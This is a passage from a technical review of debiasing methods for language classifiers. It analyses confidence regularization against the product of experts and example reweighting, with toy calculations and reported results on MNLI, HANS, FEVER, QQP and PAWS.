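| 0 (teacher's output) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.08 |

The effect grows quickly at the upper end because the temperature rises without limit as β approaches 1. At β = 0.99 the temperature is 100, and the probability of entailment falls to 0.34, just above the uniform value of one third. The differences between the wrong labels also shrink. The teacher gives neutral four times the probability of contradiction, but at β = 0.9 the ratio is only 1.15. An example with a very high β therefore teaches the student little beyond uncertainty. In QQP, where β exceeds 0.8 for more than half of the training examples, Utama and colleagues found that most targets were close to uniform.

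*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) collects several mathematical properties of temperature scaling. For a classifier, a higher temperature always means higher entropy. It never changes the order of the labels, so the most likely label stays the most likely. Of all distributions with a given entropy, temperature scaling produces the one closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

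Confidence regularization applies the temperature only to the teacher, so the student has to learn the lower confidence itself. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean describe in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and returns to a temperature of 1 afterwards. The flattening would then cancel out: if both models' scores were divided by 10 during training, a student that matched the teacher would learn the teacher's original scores, and at test time it would be as confident as the teacher was before flattening.

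The scaling cannot correct a teacher that is wrong. For example, the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge". Suppose β is 0.05 for this pair, and overlap leads the teacher to give entailment 0.70 and the annotator's label, contradiction, only 0.25. Scaling lowers the target for entailment only to 0.69, so the student learns the teacher's mistake almost unchanged, on the kind of example that could have reduced its reliance on overlap. The product of experts uses the annotator's label directly and has a very large loss on such a pair.

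### The toy set with softened targets

The toy set of 100 pairs with high overlap had a β of 0.9 for the 90 entailed pairs and 0.1 for the other 10. Suppose the teacher gives every pair's correct label a probability of 0.95. For an entailed pair, the temperature is 10, which lowers the target for entailment to 0.57. For the other 10 pairs, the temperature is 1.1, and the target for entailment is 0.07, close to the teacher's 0.05.

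A student that could see only the overlap would have to give all 100 pairs the same probability. Its loss is lowest when this probability equals the average target:

$$\frac{90 \times 0.57 + 10 \times 0.07}{100} \approx 0.52$$

With the original labels, the average would be 0.90. Overlap alone now provides almost no information about the target, much as in reweighting. But every pair keeps its original weight, and the correct label still has the highest probability in every target. To fit both 0.57 and 0.07, the student has to distinguish the two kinds of pair using something other than overlap.

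Every pair has full weight in the sense that a student 0.1 away from its target has a gradient of 0.1, whatever β is. With reweighting, a model 0.1 short of certainty has a gradient of only 0.01 on an entailed pair.

However, this does not give the entailed pairs a strong influence at the start of training. If the student begins at 0.5 for each label, the gradient on an entailed pair is 0.07, because the target is 0.57. The gradient on each of the other 10 pairs is 0.43, so the ratio is about one to six, compared with one to nine in the product of experts. The effective sample size, calculated as before, is about 50, compared with 36 in the product of experts. Utama and colleagues argue that their method gives the model enough incentive to learn from all examples, but by these numbers the initial improvement is moderate.

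The balance at 0.52 also depends on the teacher's confidence. A more confident teacher leaves more of the shortcut in the targets, because dividing large scores by 10 still leaves a noticeable difference. The average target for entailment is 0.55 if the teacher assigns each correct label a probability of 0.99, and 0.60 if it assigns 0.999.

A teacher that has learned only the shortcut is worse, because it would give entailment a probability of 0.9 on all 100 pairs. The flattened target for entailment would be 0.55 for the pairs that are entailed and 0.88 for the 10 that are not, so the exceptions would push the student most strongly towards the wrong label. Confidence regularization can weaken a shortcut only if the teacher has learned at least some of the exceptions to it in the training data.

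### Label smoothing, entropy penalties and self-distillation

Several older techniques also make a model less confident, but they do not use information about shortcuts. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct label from 1 to, say, 0.85 and divides the remainder equally among the other labels, in the same way for every example. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) describes it as distillation from a teacher that gives every label the same probability on every input.

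On the toy set, label smoothing at 0.85 lowers the average target for entailment only from 0.90 to 0.78. Overlap remains a strong sign of entailment because smoothing softens the exceptions as much as the pairs that follow the rule. Label smoothing would have to reduce the correct label to 0.53 on all 100 pairs to bring the average down to 0.52, which would leave almost nothing to learn. Confidence regularization reaches the same average by softening the 90 pairs that follow the rule and leaving the 10 exceptions nearly intact.

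An entropy penalty does not change the targets. It adds a term to the loss that rewards uncertain predictions:

$$L = -\log p_{i,c} - \lambda\, H(p_i)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's output and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Pereyra and colleagues show that this penalty is closely related to label smoothing. Both add a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and the uniform distribution, but in opposite directions. Researchers have to tune $\lambda$, which is the same for every example. In Pereyra and colleagues' experiments, the best values ranged from 0.1 for small photographs to 2.5 for machine translation. They suggested replacing the uniform distribution with other targets in later work, and a teacher's flattened output is one such target.

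Plain self-distillation is confidence regularization without the scaling. The student learns from the probabilities of a teacher with the same architecture and size. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2020) interprets the teacher's output as a separate prior for each input, an initial estimate of how likely each label is. At a very high temperature, all these priors become uniform, and the method becomes ordinary label smoothing.

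Zhang and Sabuncu tested whether varying the softness of the targets between inputs matters, or only the average amount of softening. They trained two kinds of network on three image datasets, using label smoothing and self-distillation, and adjusted the temperature so that the average target for the correct class was about 0.85 in both. Self-distillation was more accurate in every experiment, and its confidence generally matched its accuracy better, so varying the targets between inputs brought an additional benefit. The experiments did not test shortcuts, and their loss gave the original label a weight of 0.6. In confidence regularization that weight is zero, so a very high temperature removes nearly all the information about the label, not just the teacher's contribution.

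Confidence regularization also differs from self-distillation in which examples it softens most. Self-distillation gives the softest targets to examples on which the teacher is least confident. Zhang and Sabuncu's Beta smoothing, a variant that takes less compute and needs no separate teacher, also smooths an example more when the model is less confident about it. Confidence regularization softens examples most when the biased model is confident and correct, and many of these are easy. In the toy set, the teacher is equally confident on all 100 pairs, so plain self-distillation would leave the average target for entailment at 0.86.

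The usual statistical explanation of distillation gives a reason to expect that self-distillation preserves accuracy, but no reason to expect that the additional scaling step does. An annotator's label is a single draw from the possible labels of a sentence pair, while a good teacher's output estimates the probability of each one. According to *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), these estimates help because they vary less than single labels, and the best teacher is the one with the most accurate probabilities, not necessarily the highest accuracy. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) likewise reports that, during training, teachers closer to the true probabilities made the student's accuracy higher and less variable. Scaling a well-founded 0.95 down to 0.57 moves the target away from the true probability on in-distribution data.

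### Unchanged decisions

The formula used by Utama and colleagues also implies that the scaling need not reduce accuracy, though they do not make this argument. As long as β is below 1, raising the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β keeps them in the same order, so the teacher's most probable label remains the most probable after flattening.

The same input can have more than one target, because β depends on which label an annotator happened to choose. With unlimited data, the cross-entropy is lowest when the student gives each label its average target, where $t_c$ is again the true probability of label $c$ and $b_c$ the biased model's:

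$$p_k = \sum_c t_c\, \frac{\hat{p}_k^{\;1-b_c}}{\sum_m \hat{p}_m^{\;1-b_c}}$$

Every term in this sum ranks the labels in the same order as the teacher, so the sum does too. The student then predicts the same label as the teacher. Since the teacher is an ordinarily trained model, the student loses no in-distribution accuracy compared with ordinary training.

The pair with a 0.6 probability of entailment, which the product of experts gets wrong more often than not, is a useful check. A well-calibrated teacher gives it 0.6, and the biased model again gives entailment 0.9. If the annotator chose entailment, β is 0.9 and the target is 0.51. If the annotator chose non-entailment, β is 0.1 and the target is 0.59. The average is

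$$0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.4 \times 0.59 \approx 0.54$$

The student still predicts entailment and is right 60% of the time, like the ordinary model.

The same derivation shows that the benefit is limited. The product of experts changes the decision on this pair to suit data where overlap carries no information, but confidence regularization does not. An ideal student makes the same decisions as the teacher on every kind of input that the training data covers, including pairs that the teacher gets wrong because of overlap. Any gain on a challenge set must therefore come from how a finite model, trained on finite data, generalizes from softened targets.

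The argument requires three strong assumptions. The student must be flexible enough to fit the average targets exactly, the test data must come from the same distribution as the training data, and the teacher's output must depend only on the input, not on the label that one annotator gave it. The last assumption can easily fail, because the teacher produces targets for the examples it was trained on and may have memorized some of their labels.

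Suppose that the teacher has memorized them and gives the annotator's choice 0.95 each time, as in the toy set. For pairs like the 0.6 pair, the target for entailment is then 0.57 when the annotator chose entailment and 0.07 otherwise. A student that cannot tell such pairs apart learns the average:

$$0.6 \times 0.57 + 0.4 \times 0.07 \approx 0.37$$

The student predicts non-entailment, so the order of the labels has changed. With such a teacher, the student predicts entailment only if the true probability of entailment is above about 0.86. The threshold in the product of experts was 0.9, so confidence regularization would change almost as many decisions. Each target preserves the label order of its own teacher output, but averaging targets over pairs with different teacher outputs can change the order.

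This averaging is also why overlap was nearly useless in the toy set. The figure of 0.52 applied to a student that sees only overlap and so treats all 100 pairs alike. A student that could tell every pair apart would match the teacher on each one and would not need to give up the shortcut elsewhere. The possible gain and the possible harm therefore both come from the student's inability to distinguish some examples. A real student is somewhere between these extremes. One plausible account is that overlap is easy to learn and would normally dominate early in training, but with softened targets it hardly reduces the loss, so the student has to find other features sooner. The formula alone cannot show whether this happens.

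Real students do not fit their targets exactly either. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) compared student and teacher probabilities example by example. In most settings, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence, even in self-distillation, where it has the capacity to match the teacher. On language tasks, students were mostly more confident than the teacher where the teacher was already confident. On image tasks, they were often less confident than the teacher where its confidence was low. The teachers' outputs were not scaled according to bias, so the pattern may differ under confidence regularization. Fitting errors matter more with flattened targets because the label probabilities are closer together. At β = 0.9, the gap between entailment and neutral in the table is 0.11, compared with 0.91 in the teacher's output, so a much smaller error can change the predicted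 label.

*Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) summarizes an earlier result that also ties the benefits of distillation to limited data. For models with a fixed number of parameters, if there are more training examples than parameters, distillation cannot do better than direct training on the labels, even with the best possible teacher. If there are fewer, a well-chosen teacher can reduce the student's error. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters and MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, so fine-tuning falls well within the second case, where the choice of targets can matter. The result concerns accuracy on the training distribution in a simplified model, and it does not predict whether flattened targets will help on HANS.

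## What confidence regularization achieved, and where it still lost accuracy

In theory, a student can learn from softened targets without losing in-distribution accuracy, but the formula doesn't guarantee a gain on a challenge set. Utama and colleagues tested confidence regularization on MNLI, FEVER and QQP under the same conditions as competing methods. It kept or slightly raised in-distribution accuracy on MNLI and FEVER but lowered it on QQP.

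### Inference and fact verification

In the table, the ± values are standard deviations between runs. The hard-subset scores come from one run per method.

| Training data and shortcut | Ordinary training | Confidence regularization | Cost | Challenge set | Ordinary training | Confidence regularization | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, word overlap | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 84.3 ± 0.1 | 0.0 | HANS | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 69.1 ± 1.2 | 69.2 ± 2.6 |
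| MNLI, hypothesis only | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 84.6 ± 0.2 | −0.3 | Hard subset | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| FEVER, claim only | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 86.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 | Symmetric v1 | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 60.5 ± 0.4 | 61.7 ± 1.5 |
| | | | | Symmetric v2 | 64.4 ± 0.6 | 66.2 ± 0.6 | 65.5 ± 0.7 |

Confidence regularization worked best on the word-overlap shortcut, where it gained 8.0 points on HANS. The product of experts gained almost the same amount but lost 1.5 points on MNLI. The confidence-regularized student scored 0.1 points above ordinary BERT on MNLI's mismatched development set and both test sets, consistent with its result on the matched development set.

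As with the product of experts, the HANS gain came from two of the three kinds of item. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% where the hypothesis is a run of adjacent words from the premise, and from 57.9% to 67.2% where it is a complete clause, but only from 72.4% to 73.3% where it just reuses words. On the half of the adjacent-word items where the right answer is non-entailment, Utama and colleagues report 5.6% for one ordinary BERT model, 36.0% for one product-of-experts model and 43.0% for one student. Together with the average of 66.5%, this implies that the student got only about 90% of the entailed items right, whereas ordinary BERT got nearly all of them. Some of the improvement therefore came from answering "non-entailment" more often, although the student gained far more on the non-entailed items than it lost on the entailed ones.

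Against the hypothesis-only shortcut, confidence regularization gained 1.5 points on the hard subset, half as much as the product of experts. It lost roughly a quarter as much on the easy examples, where the overall and hard-subset test scores imply an accuracy of about 90%, compared with 91% for ordinary BERT and 87% for the product of experts. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher than ordinary BERT's. These are estimates from single runs, and confidence regularization scored 0.5 points below ordinary BERT on the matched test set but 0.9 points above it on the mismatched set.

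On FEVER, confidence regularization improved all three scores. On the first version of FEVER-Symmetric, it gained 1.2 points less than the product of experts, but the test set is small. Liu and colleagues count 717 pairs in the version they evaluate on, so 1.2 points would be about nine pairs. On the second version, confidence regularization gained more than the product of experts. Bigram reweighting, which needs no teacher, scored slightly higher than confidence regularization on both versions, but its in-distribution accuracy was 0.9 points lower.

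Other inference datasets are a useful further check because their shortcuts differ from those in MNLI and HANS. In later work, the same group took its MNLI models trained not to rely on word overlap and tested them on four such datasets without further training. Compared with ordinary BERT, confidence regularization gained 1.2 points on SICK and 1.4 on SciTail, but lost 0.5 on RTE and 0.6 on a diagnostic set from GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The average gain was about 0.4 points, far below the 8 points on HANS, so most of what the student learned about overlap made little difference outside the test for overlap.

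### Differences between training runs

Fine-tuning BERT twice on the same data can produce very different HANS scores. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT-base on MNLI. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and in the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, their accuracy (in percent) varied much more:

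| Kind of hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused words | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Run of adjacent words | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Complete clause | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

The models' scores ranged from 0% to 66% even on a simple swap of subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues suspect that training on MNLI has many equally good end points and that small chance differences determine which one a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this idea. Other researchers split the 100 models into two groups by their accuracy on the reused-word items and found that the groups lay in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights.

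The gain from confidence regularization is too large to be explained by chance variation between runs. The student averaged 69.1% on HANS, while a run that matched the highest score among the 100 copies in each category would reach only about 65%. The comparison is rough because the ordinary BERT models of Utama and colleagues already scored higher than the 100 copies, at 61.1% against about 57%. But the gain of 8.0 points has a standard error of about 0.7, with five runs per method, and it came almost entirely from the two categories in which ordinary runs differ least.

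Smaller differences on HANS are much less certain. The 0.1-point difference between confidence regularization and the product of experts is not meaningful, and even a one-point difference between two averages of five runs could easily be due to chance.

Confidence regularization's results varied less between runs than those of the other two debiasing methods on HANS, both versions of FEVER-Symmetric and both PAWS classes. On HANS, its standard deviation was 1.2 points, compared with 2.4 for the learned-mixin and 2.6 for the product of experts. This would benefit someone who can train a model only once. The paper does not specify whether each of the five students had its own teacher. If they shared one, the standard deviations for confidence regularization leave out the variation between teachers.

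On average, two of the 100 copies gave the same label to only 93.1% of the MNLI sentence pairs, even though their scores were nearly identical. A student that matches an ordinary model's accuracy may therefore still get different examples right.

MNLI does contain examples that a model could get right by giving up the overlap shortcut. In one premise, Ca'daan leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows another horse, Gray Cloud, from his uncle. The hypothesis swaps the two horses, so the label is contradiction. All 100 copies got this pair wrong.

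### Separating distillation from scaling

Utama and colleagues tested the teacher and the scaling separately in an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Self-distillation without scaling | 84.6 | 64.4 |
| Reweighting by the scaled teacher | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Full method | 84.3 | 69.1 |

Self-distillation alone gained 3.3 points on HANS, about two fifths of the full gain, although it uses no information about shortcuts. The scaling added another 4.7 points. The researchers conclude that the method needs both components.

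The scaling may also slightly reduce in-distribution accuracy, which isn't visible in the main comparison. The full method scored 0.3 points lower on MNLI than self-distillation alone, the natural baseline for a student trained with a teacher. Distillation may therefore have raised in-distribution accuracy by 0.3 points, and the scaling may have removed that gain. This is only a possibility, because the difference is about as large as the variation between runs and Utama and colleagues give no standard deviations for the ablation. It still matters for the comparison with the product of experts, whose main model had no teacher to offset its losses.

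The third method in the table keeps the original labels and uses the scaled teacher only to weight the examples. If $s_{i,c}$ is the scaled probability of the correct label, the loss for a batch of training examples is

$$L = -\sum_i \frac{s_{i,c}}{\sum_u s_{u,c}}\,\log p_{i,c}$$

This is a much weaker correction than the usual weight of 1 − β. In the toy set of 100 pairs with high overlap, the 90 entailed pairs would each have a weight of 0.57 and the 10 exceptions a weight of 0.93. Entailment would keep 85% of the total weight, compared with 90% in ordinary training and 50% with 1 − β, so overlap would still be a strong sign of entailment.

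The weights can even favour examples that fit the shortcut. The judge and actor pair misled the teacher, which gave the correct label a probability of only 0.25. That pair has a low β and receives a weight of 0.26, while an entailed pair with a β of 0.9 and a confident teacher would receive 0.42. The method thus gives less weight to examples that the teacher gets wrong, whether they are valuable exceptions or annotation errors. Giving annotation errors less weight might explain why it had the highest MNLI accuracy of the four.

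For these reasons, the ablation does not show that softening the targets is better than reweighting of equal strength. Clark and colleagues had already reached 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI with a weight of 1 − β. A direct test would combine that weight with self-distillation to see whether a teacher recovers the lost MNLI accuracy there too.

The ablation also leaves open how much the gain depends on β itself. Scaling by β makes the targets softer on average, and softest where the biased model is confident and correct. Self-distillation without scaling does neither. To separate the two effects, researchers could use the same temperature for every example or shuffle the values of β among the examples. If HANS accuracy stayed near 69% under either change, the information about shortcuts would be unnecessary. The toy set suggests accuracy would fall, since uniform softening there left overlap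 a strong sign of entailment, but Utama and colleagues did not run either control.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the predictions that it makes with 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should be correct. Utama and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into groups $m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the size of each group:

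$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. If a model makes 100 predictions with 95% confidence and 86 of them are correct, the gap in that group is 9 points.

| | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Learned-mixin | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 9.0 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 5.4 |
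| MNLI mismatched | 8.5 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 5.6 |

The student's calibration error was more than a third lower than ordinary BERT's. On the HANS non-entailment items with adjacent words, it was also less confident, and its more confident predictions were more often right. In practice, a system could then pass uncertain cases to a person instead of acting on a confident mistake.

The lower calibration error is good evidence that the student is less overconfident overall, but weaker evidence that its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Ordinary BERT was too confident on average, so any method that lowers confidence by a moderate amount would reduce its ECE. Dividing all its raw scores by one constant after training would do this without changing any predicted label. Utama and colleagues do not compare their student with such a correction, or with self-distillation alone.

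The targets are badly calibrated for MNLI. An entailed pair with a β of 0.9 and a clear answer has a target of about 0.42 for entailment, although the label is almost certainly right. A student that fitted this target would give entailment far too little probability on such pairs. Only 12% of the training examples have a β above 0.8, so they may have little effect on the overall expected calibration error (ECE). ECE also groups predictions by confidence, not by kind of example, so errors within a group can cancel out.

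### Paraphrase detection

On QQP, all three methods that correct for word overlap reduced in-distribution accuracy. Utama and colleagues report scores for duplicates and non-duplicates separately, so the overall scores in the table are averages weighted by the class shares Liu and colleagues give for their evaluation sets, in which duplicates make up 36.8% of QQP and 28.2% of PAWS. For the learned-mixin, these averages agree with the 86.6% and 56.8% in *DBR* (2025), a later debiasing paper.

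| Method | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | QQP overall | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates | PAWS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4 | 92.5 | 91.0 | 96.9 | 9.8 | 34.4 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 86.6 | 69.7 | 51.7 | 56.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 88.8 | 71.0 | 49.9 | 55.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 19.8 | 39.9 |

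On duplicates, confidence regularization lost 3.4 points of accuracy, compared with 7.6 for the product of experts and 10.9 for the learned-mixin. On non-duplicates, which are the larger class, it lost a point while the product of experts gained one. Overall, the two methods lost nearly the same amount, about 1.9 points for confidence regularization and 2.2 for the product of experts, but confidence regularization gained only 5.5 points on PAWS, while the product of experts gained 21.5.

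Accuracy on PAWS exaggerates the rivals' success, because always answering "non-duplicate" would score 71.8% on this test set, more than any of the methods. Liu and colleagues saw PAWS scores rise in heavily pruned models whose QQP accuracy was falling sharply. A fairer measure is the average of the accuracies on duplicates and non-duplicates, which is 50% for any constant answer. By this measure, ordinary BERT scored 53.4%, confidence regularization 55.4%, and the two rivals between 60% and 61%. The rivals' advantage over confidence regularization shrinks from 16 points or more to about 5. Part of that could still come from a general shift towards answering "non-duplicate" that happens to help on PAWS.

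Utama and colleagues interpret the student's result as a balance point beyond which accuracy on non-duplicates cannot rise without a loss on duplicates. However, the student had already lost 5.9 points on PAWS duplicates, so it had also traded accuracy on duplicates for accuracy on non-duplicates, though less than its rivals had. The results don't show that its balance is the best one, and someone who cares equally about both classes would choose one of the rivals on PAWS.

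The same group later published F1 scores for this task and added example reweighting with the usual weight of 1 − β. On QQP, reweighting scored 85.5 for duplicates and 91.9 for non-duplicates, compared with 85.0 and 91.3 for confidence regularization. On PAWS, the scores were 49.7 and 51.2 for reweighting and 49.0 and 30.9 for confidence regularization. Reweighting, the simplest correction, therefore preserved in-distribution accuracy at least as well and did much better on PAWS non-duplicates. The product of experts had the highest F1 on PAWS non-duplicates, 61.2, but the lowest on QQP duplicates, 84.3.

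### Why the method did worse on QQP

Utama and colleagues attribute the loss to QQP's large share of biased examples. The biased model classifies almost 80% of the training examples correctly using only overlap features, and β is above 0.8 for 53% of the dataset, compared with 12% of MNLI. The researchers suggest that the nearly uniform targets contain too little information for the student to reach its best in-distribution accuracy.

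Suppose there are two labels and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.95. If β is 0.8, the temperature is 5 and flattening lowers the target to 0.64. For more than half of the dataset, such a teacher's targets for the correct label would therefore be at most 0.64, which is close enough to 0.5 that a small error by the student is enough to change the prediction.

The comparison with MNLI somewhat overstates how unusual QQP is. The researchers compare the biased model's 80% with a random baseline of 50%, but always answering "non-duplicate" would be right for 63.1% of the training pairs. Even a biased model that has learned nothing gives a higher β on average with two labels than with three. Some pairs with a high β are also just easy. Two questions with no words in common are usually not duplicates, and treating them that way does no harm. The scaling softens the targets for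 these pairs as much as for misleading ones.

The errors fit the researchers' explanation fairly well. The student lost accuracy on both duplicates and non-duplicates, which suggests that it was less able to tell them apart. If it had only moved its decision boundary towards "non-duplicate", it would have lost accuracy on duplicates and gained some on non-duplicates, as the product of experts did. The larger loss on duplicates suggests that the student also leaned towards "non-duplicate", because it could not distinguish duplicates with high overlap from the exceptions.

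A scarcity of exact counterexamples for the teacher to learn from cannot fully explain the result on QQP, because counterexamples are similarly rare in MNLI, where the method gained as much as the product of experts. The share of softened targets remains the better candidate explanation, but no experiment isolates its effect, for example by lowering the maximum β on QQP.

Utama and colleagues tested the effect of including more counterexamples in the training data. They added 2,500 PAWS pairs to QQP in steps and kept the remaining 10,000 or so for testing. As the number of added pairs grew, ordinary BERT became more accurate on PAWS non-duplicates and slowly less accurate on duplicates. Both changes were larger with the product of experts, which reached 93% accuracy on non-duplicates but fell to about 40% on duplicates.

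With all 2,500 pairs, confidence regularization was 77.05% accurate overall on the PAWS test data, compared with 71.63% for ordinary BERT. The product of experts would be about 76% accurate if the test data has the same class shares as PAWS as a whole, but its accuracy differs much more between the two classes than that of confidence regularization.

The added data had a much larger effect than the choice of method. The 2,500 pairs increased the training set by only 0.7%, yet ordinary BERT's accuracy on PAWS roughly doubled. Confidence regularization added another 5.4 points, about as much as it had without the extra pairs. PAWS no longer tests out-of-distribution accuracy in this experiment, because the model has trained on examples of the same kind. The result supports using confidence regularization alongside better data, but it is limited evidence of how the method would perform on a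 dataset like QQP for which nobody has collected counterexamples.

### Use by other researchers

Many later papers include confidence regularization in their comparisons, but few provide new evidence about it. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) treats it as one of three standard methods, along with example reweighting and product of experts. *DBR* also lists it, but copies the scores from an earlier paper instead of retraining the models, so its table does not confirm them.

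Some researchers have adapted the method to question answering. According to *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022), Wu and colleagues extended it in 2020 to correct for several shortcuts at once, using the predictions of several biased models. *Think Twice* (2023) compares confidence regularization with the learned-mixin on SQuAD, using the same biased models for both. BERT-base is both the biased model and the teacher in that comparison, so the biased model is no longer smaller than the main one.

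Liu and colleagues provide independent evidence on the trade-off from a search for sparse subnetworks, which are versions of a model with most of the weights set to zero. They started with an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT and learned only which weights to remove, leaving the rest unchanged. They ran the search with three losses: example reweighting, the product of experts and confidence regularization. All three almost always improved challenge-set accuracy over the full BERT model. Confidence regularization brought only mild gains but preserved more in-distribution accuracy than the other two. This matches the pattern on QQP and the MNLI hard subset, although choosing which weights to remove is a different problem from training a student.

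Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained their own confidence-regularized model, using a biased model that had seen only a small part of the data. Their results confirm that HANS scores are noisy. On the non-entailment items with reused words, ordinary BERT averaged 38.9% accuracy over five runs, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points, and confidence regularization averaged 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points.

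Mendelson and Belinkov mainly asked whether a debiased model still represents the shortcut internally. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from BERT's vector for each sentence pair whether all words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Its accuracy was 88.8% for ordinary BERT and 92.3% for confidence regularization. They also measured how efficiently the probe could encode the answers using the vector, compared with random guessing. This compression ratio rose from 3.2 for ordinary BERT to 4.6 for confidence regularization, so information about overlap had become easier to extract. The product of experts and the debiased focal loss had similar effects.

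Confidence regularization gives the student soft targets for pairs in which overlap leads to the right answer and firm targets for the exceptions, so the student has to recognize overlap to fit them. The loss discourages confidence based on overlap, but it doesn't train the student to stop detecting overlap.

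## How the quality of the bias signal changes the cost

The product of experts, example reweighting and confidence regularization all depend on β, which can be wrong in two ways. The biased model may be more or less confident than its features justify, which makes the correction too strong or too weak. It may also give a high β to examples that the main model already classifies from better evidence, so the method weakens their training signal unnecessarily.

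### Over- and underconfident biased models

In the toy set of 100 pairs with high overlap, the true rate of entailment is 0.9, so a calibrated biased model gives entailment a probability of 0.9. The table shows what happens when its estimate is too low or too high. The other two columns give the probability of entailment that a main model would learn if it could see only the overlap. A value of 0.5 means that overlap no longer favours either label. For confidence regularization, the teacher again gives every correct label a probability of 0.95.

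| Biased model's estimate | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

In the product of experts, the learned probability is proportional to the true rate divided by the biased model's estimate. With a true entailment rate of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.97, the ratios are 0.9 / 0.97 ≈ 0.93 for entailment and 0.1 / 0.03 ≈ 3.33 for non-entailment, which gives entailment a probability of 0.22 after rescaling. The seven-point error in the biased model reverses the shortcut, making overlap a strong sign of non-entailment. An estimate of 0.8 leaves part of the original shortcut in place. Example reweighting gives the same numbers because there are only two labels.

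Confidence regularization reacts much less than the product of experts, because with two labels, flattening cannot push the target for a correct label below one half. Even if the biased model were certain of entailment on all 100 pairs, the average target would be about 0.46, while the probability learned in the product of experts would approach zero.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, prove two theorems about such errors. They assume two equally common labels, an ideal main model with unlimited data, and the same independence between shortcut and other features that underlies the product of experts. The theorems also cover a form of reweighting that divides each example's loss by β.

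According to one theorem on in-distribution accuracy, the main model departs from the best in-distribution prediction exactly when the biased model gives the best label a higher probability than the whole input justifies. The product of experts mislabeled the pair with a 0.6 probability of entailment under this same switching rule.

The other theorem concerns robustness. Take the group of inputs to which the biased model gives the same probability $l$ for a label. Its calibration error on the group is

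$$\bigl|\,l - P(\text{label} \mid \text{group})\,\bigr|$$

Xiong and colleagues measure success by how often the main model picks the label that would be most probable without the shortcut. Once the calibration error exceeds a threshold, this rate falls as the error grows.

Let $t$ be the probability that a high-overlap pair is entailed, given everything in its two sentences. On data where overlap carries no information, entailment is the better prediction only when $t$ exceeds 0.9, the true entailment rate among high-overlap pairs in MNLI. The main model instead predicts entailment when $t$ exceeds the biased model's estimate of that rate. If the estimate is 0.97, the main model predicts non-entailment for pairs with a $t$ between 0.9 and 0.97, although entailment is the better prediction both on MNLI and without the shortcut. These errors lower in-distribution accuracy without improving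 robustness. If the estimate is 0.8, the main model predicts entailment for pairs with a $t$ between 0.8 and 0.9, which raises accuracy on MNLI but lowers it on data without the shortcut. Calibrating an overconfident biased model should therefore reduce the loss of in-distribution accuracy, while calibrating an underconfident one should increase it.

The threshold depends partly on how clear the labels are. If the evidence other than overlap always determined the label with at least 95% certainty, no pair would have a $t$ between 0.32 and 0.99. Estimates of 0.8 and 0.97 would then lead to the same decisions as 0.9. People often disagree about inference labels, so small calibration errors matter more in inference tasks. On images, where it is usually obvious whether something is a bird or an elephant, Xiong and colleagues found no consistent benefit from calibration.

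### Calibrating the biased model first

Xiong and colleagues add a stage between training the biased model and training the main one. They tried two ways to calibrate the biased model. Temperature scaling divides all its raw scores by a single number, which they fit by minimizing cross-entropy. Dirichlet calibration is more flexible. It takes the logarithms of the biased model's probabilities, applies a fitted matrix $W$ and, optionally, an offset $v$, and converts the result back into probabilities:

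$$\tilde{b}_i = \text{softmax}(W \ln b_i + v)$$

It can correct each label separately, and it can change which label comes first.

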